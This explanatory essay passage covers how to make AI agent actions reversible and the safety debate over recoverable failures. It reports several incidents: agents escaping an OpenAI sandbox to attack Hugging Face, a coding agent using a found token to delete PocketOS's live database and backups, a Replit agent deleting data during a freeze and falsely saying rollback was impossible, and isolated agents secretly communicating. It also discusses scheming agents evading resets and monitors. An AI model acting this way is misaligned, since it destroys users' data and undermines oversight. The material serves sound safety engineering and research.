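A sandbox lowers the cost of discarding work only while the work stays inside it. A developer can test a new web page there for days, but once customers have seen the published page, the sandbox no longer reduces the cost of discarding it.

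The sandbox also has to keep agents inside. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in a sandbox that it said was separate from its own systems and the public internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would escape. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

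Even a small chance that a sandboxed run has caused damage outside the sandbox can add more to the expected cost of discarding it than the wasted work does. If deleting the run wastes $1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $50,000 in outside damage adds $50 to the expected cost.

Separating test systems from live ones helps little if an agent can find an access token that works on both. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the trouble began in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent found an access token on a developer's machine and used it on the live database, which the cloud provider Railway hosted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails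 fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access.

### Drafts and previews

A preview shows what a change would do before it takes effect. On Railway, a user can collect several changes to a project, review the differences and then deploy them together. Before deploying, the user can drop one change without losing the work in the others, and the dropped change has no effects to undo. The reviewer still has to spend time reading, and good changes have to wait for the review.

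A preview can be wrong if the software's records are wrong. Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers and databases, can list everything it is about to create, change or delete. It bases this list partly on a state file, which records what already exists. Without that file, it proposes to build everything again, even what already exists. A preview can also go out of date if someone changes the system before the deployment, so the software should check for changes just before it acts.

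The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's previews by sending its request straight to the API, the interface that other programs use. The API carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. A developer who relies on previews therefore has to block any way of bypassing them.

### Delayed execution

Railway also had a delay that could have saved the database. When someone deleted a volume (a storage disk) from Railway's web dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on April 13, 2026, a Railway employee told a customer that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Less than two weeks later, the PocketOS agent deleted its database through the API. Railway (2026) then extended the window to API deletions.

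The same deletion was therefore easy to undo if made through one interface but very hard if made through the other. A developer who classifies tools by reversibility has to check which interface the tool uses as well as what action it takes.

A delay postpones the point at which an action becomes irreversible, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake before then. Suppose people notice half of all wrong deletions within six hours, and half of the remaining ones in each further six hours. With a 48-hour delay, they would catch all but one in 256. But if the data is an old archive and people take 30 days to notice half the mistakes, they would catch fewer than 5% with the same delay.

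Delays work well for deletions because people rarely need data to disappear at once. They work less well for refunds, since every customer with a valid refund claim would have to wait too. Even with deletions, private data could leak during the extra 48 hours.

### Snapshots before a change

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. *Parallax*, the agent security system whose text classifier blocked legitimate emails, takes one before any destructive action. A process separate from the agent takes the snapshot, so *Parallax* can keep it out of the agent's reach even if an attacker controls the agent.

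Restoring a snapshot is usually much easier than rebuilding lost data, but it discards every change made since the snapshot. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders a day and saves a snapshot every night. If an agent damages the database at a random time and the shop notices immediately, restoring the last snapshot loses 100 orders on average. With a snapshot from just before the agent's change, the shop would lose almost none. But if the shop takes a day to notice the damage, restoring either snapshot also erases the 200 orders placed in the meantime. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole file likewise erased a second writer's work.

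A snapshot also has to survive the action it protects against. PocketOS's provider, Railway, stored the database's backups on the same volume as the live data. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, one request deleted both and caused a 30-hour outage. The newest recoverable backup was three months old, according to the founder's statement, reposted as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. For the shop with 200 orders a day, a backup that old would mean losing about 18,000 orders. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

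### Exact undo

The software can reverse a single action instead of restoring the whole system. For example, it can delete a file the agent created or switch off a setting the agent switched on. This preserves unrelated work that other people have done since, but it can break work that builds on the change.

When an agent has taken several actions, the software normally has to undo the latest one first. For example, if the agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the software has to remove the file before it can remove the folder.

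The software also needs an accurate record of what happened. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini coding agent tried to create a folder and move a user's files into it. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked the agent to reverse its work, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

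Agents can also give up on recovery too early. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly suggests that recovery may need to rely on people or separate software, because the confusion that caused the damage can also interfere with the repair.

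### Compensation and the saga pattern

Compensation, such as canceling a hotel room for a fee, reduces a loss but doesn't eliminate it. When a task includes several actions that can be compensated for, engineers often use a saga, a pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987.

An ordinary database transaction is all or nothing. Other users can't see its changes until it finishes, and if it fails, the database discards them all. To do this, the database may have to lock records while the transaction runs, which is impractical for a task that takes hours or involves several companies. A saga splits the task into steps that take effect one at a time. Each step T has a compensating step C. If step j fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed part in reverse order:

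C_(j−1), C_(j−2), ..., C_1.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne as an example. Suppose the train booking fails, and canceling the first two bookings costs the amounts shown:

| Step | Booking | Result | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Booked | Cancel for $150 |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | Booked | Cancel for $40 |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | Failed | None needed |
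| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | Not attempted | None needed |
| 5 | Flight home | Not attempted | None needed |

The software cancels the hotel, then the flight, and the traveler loses $190. If the train is the booking most likely to fail, the traveler could avoid this loss by booking it first, as long as its date doesn't depend on the other bookings.

A saga's unfinished work is visible to other people. Until the booking was cancelled, the hotel had one room fewer to offer and may have turned another guest away. A cancellation can also fail or miss its deadline, and then a person has to sort out what remains. Compensation can't undo a disclosure, although a company can replace a leaked password to prevent further misuse.

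SagaLLM uses the pattern to coordinate several agents. For each booking in a trip, it stores the confirmation number, the cancellation rules and the other bookings that depend on it. It keeps this record outside the models because they can lose track of earlier events in a long task. After a failure, the system runs the necessary cancellations and then replans only the affected part of the trip.

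Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning puzzles without making any real bookings. In one puzzle, a traffic accident at 1:00 p.m. delayed a group traveling from an airport to a wedding. The model DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which the driver left for the airport at 1:00, although the driver had arrived there at 12:40. An agent that made this kind of mistake with real bookings could cancel something it had never booked or leave an unwanted booking in place. The study describes such errors in detail but doesn't measure how often SagaLLM recovers successfully.

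*STRATUS* (Kang et al., 2025) applies the same reverse-order recovery to cloud systems. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it. Each attempted fix is a short transaction with a saved starting point and a list of executed actions. The system measures how severe the problem is, and if an attempt makes it worse, an undo agent reverses the actions. The paper calls this rule transactional no-regression.

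For example, suppose a website is failing on 5% of requests. An agent raises one server's memory limit and sends more traffic to it, and the failure rate rises to 12%. The undo agent moves the extra traffic back and then lowers the limit, so the next attempt can start from the original state. The researchers found that being able to undo and retry was essential for solving complex faults. But customers who saw an error during the failed attempt may already have left. The rule also depends on how severity is measured, so an action that deleted old records without causing any failed requests might pass.

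Results from live systems are scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, lists this kind of rollback among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Going back to the earliest conflict

Undoing a whole saga can be wasteful. If the train to Cologne is full, the traveler could keep the flight and the Berlin hotel and take a bus instead. In an experiment with changing instructions, Zhai and colleagues studied how far back an agent should go.

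Zhai and colleagues distinguish between the text an agent is working from and the changes it has made to the world. The software can always delete text and return the agent to an earlier point in its reasoning. Changes to the world may be harder to reverse. For example, an agent can't unsend an email, however well it plans. They conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility".

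The argument covers each completed action that conflicts with the user's new instructions. If the action had no effect, nothing needs undoing. If it was reversible, the agent has to undo it exactly, which usually takes little effort. If it was compensable, the agent has to carry out the remedy, and no algorithm can avoid this. If it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

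Once an agent's action has taken effect, even a smarter agent can't avoid the cost of discarding it. A developer can reduce that cost in advance by adding a cancellation command to a tool or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

They also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools that have no effect or an exact undo. If six of twelve tools qualify, the ratio is 0.5, and they infer that at least half the actions in a run will have effects that can't be exactly undone. This assumes the agent uses its tools about equally often. For an agent that looks up 50 orders for every refund, the share would be far smaller.

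Their rule for going back is simple. Let i be the position of the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. The agent returns to the point after action

k = i − 1

and plans the rest again. Stopping later would leave the conflicting action in place. Going back further would only add actions to undo and work to repeat.

In one test, an agent planning an event completed eight harmless or reversible steps, then sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. The user then changed the dinner to an outdoor barbecue. Under the rule, the agent kept the eight steps, compensated for the proposal and made a new plan, and it scored 3.00 out of 5 for quality. An agent that started over ran out of steps before finishing and scored 1.67.

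The rule is the best one only among methods that keep every step up to some point in the run and discard the rest. Suppose the agent has booked all five parts of the Berlin trip and the user wants a different Berlin hotel. The rule cancels that hotel and everything booked after it, including a return flight that still fits. A system that tracks dependencies, as SagaLLM does, could cancel only the hotel.

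The main experiment covered 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks. The table shows averages for six of the seven methods:

| What the agent did | Quality (1–5) | Completed actions discarded | Undo and compensation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the final instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Started over | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Went back to just before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
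| Went back to a regular checkpoint | 2.96 | 3.35 | 2.26 |
| Carried on with the new instructions, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored the new instructions | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

Starting over discarded 14.6 times as many actions as going back to the earliest conflict, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance.

The ratio of 14.6 depends heavily on when the user changed the instructions. In the main experiment, the change came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the rule of going back to the earliest conflict discarded about one action. The researchers also varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the model. When the change came after all such actions were complete, the rule discarded an average of 2.10 actions and starting over discarded 7.67, a ratio of only 3.7.

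When the user added a restriction, such as a lower budget, undoing earlier actions scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for carrying on. Undoing made almost no difference when the user only added a request, such as inviting another team (3.60 with undoing, 3.63 without).

The agent must also be able to make a good new plan. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rule still discarded only one action per run, compared with 13.57 for starting over. But the rule's quality score was 2.07, about the same as ignoring the change (2.08) and lower than starting over (2.48).

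### Finding a way back before acting

A developer can also require a recovery plan before the agent acts. This is how the gate that Kang and colleagues built decides which customer-service actions to refuse. When the agent proposes a change, the software:

1. reads the current state from the database and the record of completed actions;
2. works backward through the proposed actions, looking up an inverse or a compensation for each;
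3. scores each recovery step, with the weakest one deciding the result.

The scores come from a list that a person has written by hand for each set of tools. For a compensation, the score is

w × (1 − loss),

where w is the person's confidence in the entry and "loss" is a number from 0 to 1 for what the remedy leaves unrepaired. If w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and the gate refuses the action.

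If the software can't find a recovery sequence, it can show which step could not be undone. Even a sequence it finds may not work. The software neither runs the sequence nor fully simulates the state after the action, so Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis. For example, a customer might spend a refund, or a cancellation deadline might pass, before anyone tries to use the sequence.

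The gate's mixed results on customer-service tasks came from a version that refuses outright. The researchers also wrote one that asks the user for confirmation, which might block fewer useful actions, but they have no comparable results for it.

### Recovering a deleted database

Researchers rarely measure whether recovery works. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and only 27 (6%) offered a way to roll back. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey's searches targeted work on rollback and related topics, so poorly targeted searches are unlikely to explain the low count, although the survey describes it as an estimate, not a census.

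Accounts of accidents provide some of the missing figures. On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, was using Claude Code to set up a new website. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he explains that the new site shared a cloud setup with the live course platform to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate.

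Grigorev had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the live systems and began creating duplicates of them. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete the duplicates.

While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which described the live platform. It then ran a Terraform command that deletes everything listed in the state file, explaining that this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates individually. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he didn't intervene. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with all the automated snapshots. The database had held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings.

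Recovery took about 24 hours:

| Approximate time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 p.m. | The agent deleted the live systems |
| Midnight | Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider |
| 12:30 a.m. | AWS found a snapshot that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account |
| 1–2 a.m. | A support engineer discussed the case by phone and passed it to an internal team |
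| 10 p.m. | The database was working again |

One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had to rebuild the servers and network, and the faster support added about 10% to the cloud bill. The recovery depended on a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and had no reason to count on, and without it the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

Grigorev now stores extra backups outside Terraform's control and has turned on protection against deletion. Agents no longer run Terraform commands, and Grigorev reviews each plan before running it. Every night, software builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. It keeps this copy until the next night's test succeeds, so there is always a usable replacement about a day old.

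## Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Grigorev now keeps a tested database backup that is about a day old, so a bad command should destroy at most about a day of students' work. In 2021 the researcher Paul Christiano asked how much easier AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would be if every decision had similarly limited consequences. He called a setting low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behavior over a long period.

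### Christiano's argument

In a low-stakes setting, Christiano argued, developers need a good objective, which is the measure of success that they train the model on, and they need to keep training. The argument has three premises:

1. Each decision matters little, so the developers can afford some mistakes.
2. Retraining is fast compared with the damage. Developers can collect data on what went wrong and update the model before the mistakes add up to something serious. In the meantime, no AI system can corrupt the training process or seize resources.
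3. People can evaluate outcomes well enough to tell the model which decisions were good.

Models often meet situations unlike those in their training, but together these premises remove that difficulty. A returns agent trained on clothing orders might at first handle tablets badly. If the early mistakes are tolerable, the developers can add them to the training data and the agent will adapt, so nobody has to predict every tricky case. In a high-stakes setting, the first unfamiliar case could do lasting harm.

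Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of preventing rare catastrophes, and to work on the objective first. He did not claim that the real world is low-stakes.

### The bound

Christiano's formal goal compares the system with an aligned one of similar ability. The total loss should be at most of order

ρk√T.

- ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can matter. It is the difference in expected value between the best and worst choices, assuming the system behaves well afterward.
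- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the lessons from one decision can affect a later one.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects its behavior. If a thousand copies of an agent work at once, k can be large even when the developers retrain every day.

Suppose a decision can lose at most one point, k is 10, and the system makes 10,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is then 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 points, or 0.1 points per decision. The bound per decision falls as the system makes more decisions, reaching 0.01 points after a million.

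If one decision can lose a million points instead, the bound rises to a billion points, or 100,000 per decision. Both bounds allow 1,000 of the worst possible decisions. A shop can survive 1,000 one-dollar mistakes, but a guarantee that allows 1,000 disasters is useless. Waiting for the average to fall wouldn't help either, because getting it back to 0.1 would take 10^16 decisions, or more than 300 million years at one per second.

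The definition of ρ ensures that each decision's damage counts only once. Suppose a perfect run of three decisions is worth 100 points. After the system's first decision, the best result still possible is 98. After the second it is still 98, and after the third it is 93. The three losses are 2, 0 and 5, and they add up to the full gap of 7. If training keeps these losses small on average, it also keeps the total small.

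The square root comes from a theorem about gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error. The theorem requires the error to be a convex function of the model's settings, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the proof doesn't cover them.

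Christiano argues informally that if training a neural network can't find the best possible model, this should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must already show that an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. Christiano also thought the experiments known at the time broadly fitted the theory, and was prepared to change this view if later ones didn't.

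### Where the argument can fail

Small harms can add up without anyone understanding them. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't tell what the pieces were for.

Suppose an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by 50 cents each. No single overcharge matters, but together they total $5,000. Retraining will tend to remove the overcharging if the objective counts it as a loss, but will encourage it if the objective counts only revenue. Christiano replies that the second case is a failure of the objective, which is the problem the low-stakes setting isolates. Isolating the problem makes it clearer but doesn't make it easier to solve.

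Some sequences of small steps are high-stakes from the start. For example, an agent might collect ten access permissions that together let it delete a company's records. Collecting them causes almost no loss if the agent behaves well afterward, but the command that deletes the records can cause a total loss, so ρ is large.

The third premise fails when people can't judge the outcomes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply Christiano's definition to an agent that does AI research. They let ε′ stand for the share of cases that the system still gets wrong after successful training, and the bound becomes

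ρk√T + ρε′T.

The new term grows as fast as the number of decisions, so its average never falls. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and an error rate of 1%, the two parts compare as follows:

| Decisions | Loss per decision from slow learning | Loss per decision from remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.01 |

After a million decisions, faster retraining helps less than better evaluation. Buhl and colleagues hope to improve evaluation with debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person (or a model imitating one) judges the result. This could help people check work they couldn't assess alone. But a debater may win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find, and judges may share biases. The judges' random errors should average out during training, but the model would learn to exploit systematic ones.

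Harm can also surface too late. Suppose a shop's agent makes 100 decisions a day and the shop retrains it weekly, so k is about 700. If customers take 90 days to dispute a wrong charge, the agent isn't retrained on the mistake for 97 days, so k is 9,700 and the bound is about 14 times as large. Christiano answers that training can use the best available prediction of an outcome instead of waiting for the outcome. But the prediction then has to be good, so the problem of evaluation returns.

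A model might also behave well during training and differently once in use. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue the same debates and training after deployment. They say this gives developers time to correct the change in a low-stakes setting but fails in a high-stakes one, where even a few errors can do great harm before the next update.

### Stakes and discard cost

In the rule for when to reject an output, the stakes are H, the harm from using a bad one, and the discard cost is D. The table gives an example of each combination, with invented amounts:

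| | Cheap to discard | Costly to discard |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-stakes** | A paragraph for a product page. D = 1 cent, H = $5. Reject if the chance that it is bad exceeds 0.2%. | A week of agent work on an internal report. D = $2,000, H = $3,000. Reject above 67%. |
| **High-stakes** | A batch of training data that nobody has used yet. D = $500, H = $10 million. Reject above 0.005%. | A half-finished transfer of a hospital's records. D = $100,000, H = $10 million. Reject above 1%. |

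A flawed batch of training data could change every later decision a model makes, so the stakes are high. But before training begins, the developer can delete the batch and collect another. After training, the developer may have to discard the model too, and can't take back anything the model has already done.

The wasted week is the opposite case. Losing $2,000 of work is annoying, but a mistake in the report does little harm, and the company can correct it later. Saving intermediate versions would reduce the waste, while a strict safety filter would mostly increase it by rejecting good reports.

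Both stopping and continuing the transfer of the hospital's records can do serious damage, as with the shop's database transfer. So before the transfer starts, the hospital has to prepare a safe way to stop it.

### Choosing a strategy

A developer can reduce expected harm by making bad actions rarer, using stricter filters and more reliable models. The developer can also reduce the harm each bad action does by limiting the model's authority and making its actions reversible, which lowers ρ.

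Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, ten of them are bad, and each bad action does $1,000 of harm. The developer can choose among four remedies:

- A stricter filter blocks nine of the ten bad actions, but also 1% of the good ones.
- A more reliable model makes half as many mistakes.
- Narrower authority limits the harm from each mistake to $100, but staff have to handle 300 larger jobs at $10 each.
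- Better undo tools let staff reverse nine of the ten bad actions for $100 each.

The table shows the monthly loss, leaving out the price of each remedy:

| Remedy | A block costs 1 cent | A block costs $100 | A block costs $100 and nothing can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Stricter filter | $1,001 | $11,890 | $11,890 |
| More reliable model | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
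| Narrower authority | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Better undo tools | $1,900 | $1,900 | $10,000 |

Stricter filtering is better when rejected outputs are easy to replace and the filter can recognize the bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because readers didn't miss them. In the example, using the filter is better than having no filter as long as blocking an output costs less than about $83.

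Filtering can still be an option when the stakes are high. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a system could generate many candidate actions and evaluate them before carrying any out, so that little is lost by rejecting one. They expect this to reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because a disastrous action could still pass the evaluation.

**A more reliable model** helps at every step, including steps that no filter checks, and it causes no false alarms. It is the best choice when mistakes are common enough to measure and the agent needs broad authority. In the last column, the more reliable model would have to prevent more than 60% of mistakes to do better than narrowing the agent's authority.

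It is much harder to show that a model almost never makes a catastrophic mistake. If a model passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble the situations the model will face in use.

Narrowing a model's authority works even if nobody can recognize a bad action or the model is trying to do harm, provided the limits hold. It is the strongest option when most of the work needs little authority. For example, an agent that only looks up orders doesn't need permission to issue refunds. But if the agent's whole job is to issue refunds, it can't do that job without the permission.

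Spending on reversibility lets the agent keep its useful powers. It is the better choice when people notice mistakes in time and can reverse most of the harm. If staff caught only three of the ten bad actions, the loss would be $7,300, and the more reliable model would be better.

Buhl and colleagues combine all four in their plan for the research agent. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. Training through debate is meant to keep its error rate low. A separate checking process then runs several debates about the paper, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Finally, they reset the data center.

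Suppose each check passes 95% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, and the checks are independent. If a paper must pass three checks, 0.8% of bad papers get through and about 14% of good ones are rejected. Each good paper rejected wastes 12 hours of computing, which is probably acceptable to a company if a false result could mislead its safety research.

The reset matters because sabotage may require several bad actions. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and ruining the research takes ten bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. If errors instead accumulate over ten runs, the chance is 54%. A scheming agent might coordinate its errors, so Buhl and colleagues also worry that it could interfere with the reset or act consistently across runs without communicating. They say current techniques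 are not good enough to make the overall argument strong.

Combining methods helps most when they fail under different conditions. If two checks each miss 10% of bad actions independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for alignment methods. Every method can fail under some conditions, so a developer who adds layers needs to know whether the layers fail under the same ones.

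### Learning from recoverable failures

Developers can improve all four strategies by learning from mistakes they survive. Researchers disagree about how much those lessons would help with an AI system that could cause an unrecoverable disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that tests on weaker AI may not help enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into two periods. "Before" lasts as long as AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. "After" begins when AI could do so if it preferred to. Tests can fail safely only Before, but the methods being tested have to work After.

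Testing an AI in a low-stakes setting has been compared to testing a future dictator by putting the person in charge of a town. Someone who behaves well while the townspeople can remove them may behave differently with an army. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that finds a real opportunity. Even a long record of success may not show that an AI will be safe when the stakes are high. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail for a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light.

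In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives an example of an error that disabled the means of correcting it. In November 1982, engineers radioed a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact. PocketOS had a similar weakness, since one request was able to delete both its database and its backups. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, though, that the Viking engineers might have caught their error with more careful testing on Earth.

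Boaz Barak (2025), an alignment researcher, argues for optimism in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Barak expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each doing real work. Developers would only have to apply lessons from one model to the next, which is a much smaller step than going from today's chatbots to superintelligence. If models were developing a tendency to act secretly against instructions, it would probably show up in increasingly large failures. To avoid this, a model would have to hide the tendency perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks that if disaster came, it would be because people had many chances to prevent it and failed each time.

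In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, which fits the prediction that there will be visible failures before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that because AI abilities are uneven, a model might overestimate itself and fail partway through something dangerous, which is a reason to expect more such failures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will there be warning shots?* that such warnings are unlikely to be clear, and that people have already seen models cheat and deceive.

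Seeing a failure doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. One commenter in the discussion with Barak describes a cycle in which a company notices a problem, reduces it without eliminating it, and builds a more capable model whose remaining faults are harder to detect. Another points out that developers can keep improving a monitor, but its final test comes when an AI really can take over, and they can't repeat that test if the monitor fails. Barak accepts that companies might explain failures away.

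Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, takes a position between the two. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he calls "generalization without room for mistakes" the most fundamental problem in controlling what AI systems want. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that an AI must behave safely whenever it actually has an opportunity to do catastrophic harm, but does not need perfect values in every imaginable situation. Developers could therefore make the problem easier by giving AI systems fewer such opportunities.

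Both sides accept that early failures teach something, but they disagree about how much of it will still apply later, and general analogies can't settle that. The risk of disaster also depends on the number of unrecoverable steps. If developers' methods have a 95% chance of carrying over to each step, the risk is 5% for one step and about 40% for ten independent steps.

A shop faces a small version of the problem when it raises its agent's refund limit from $10 to $1,000. After 10,000 small refunds, it can estimate how often the agent will refund the wrong card, because that mistake probably doesn't depend on the amount. It knows much less about fraud, since people who wouldn't bother to trick an agent out of $10 may try for $1,000. The shop can raise the limit gradually and hold large refunds for a day to discover new kinds of fraud while it can still cancel the payments. Yudkowsky and Soares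 doubt that developers of superintelligence would have any such holding period, so they want to stop its development.
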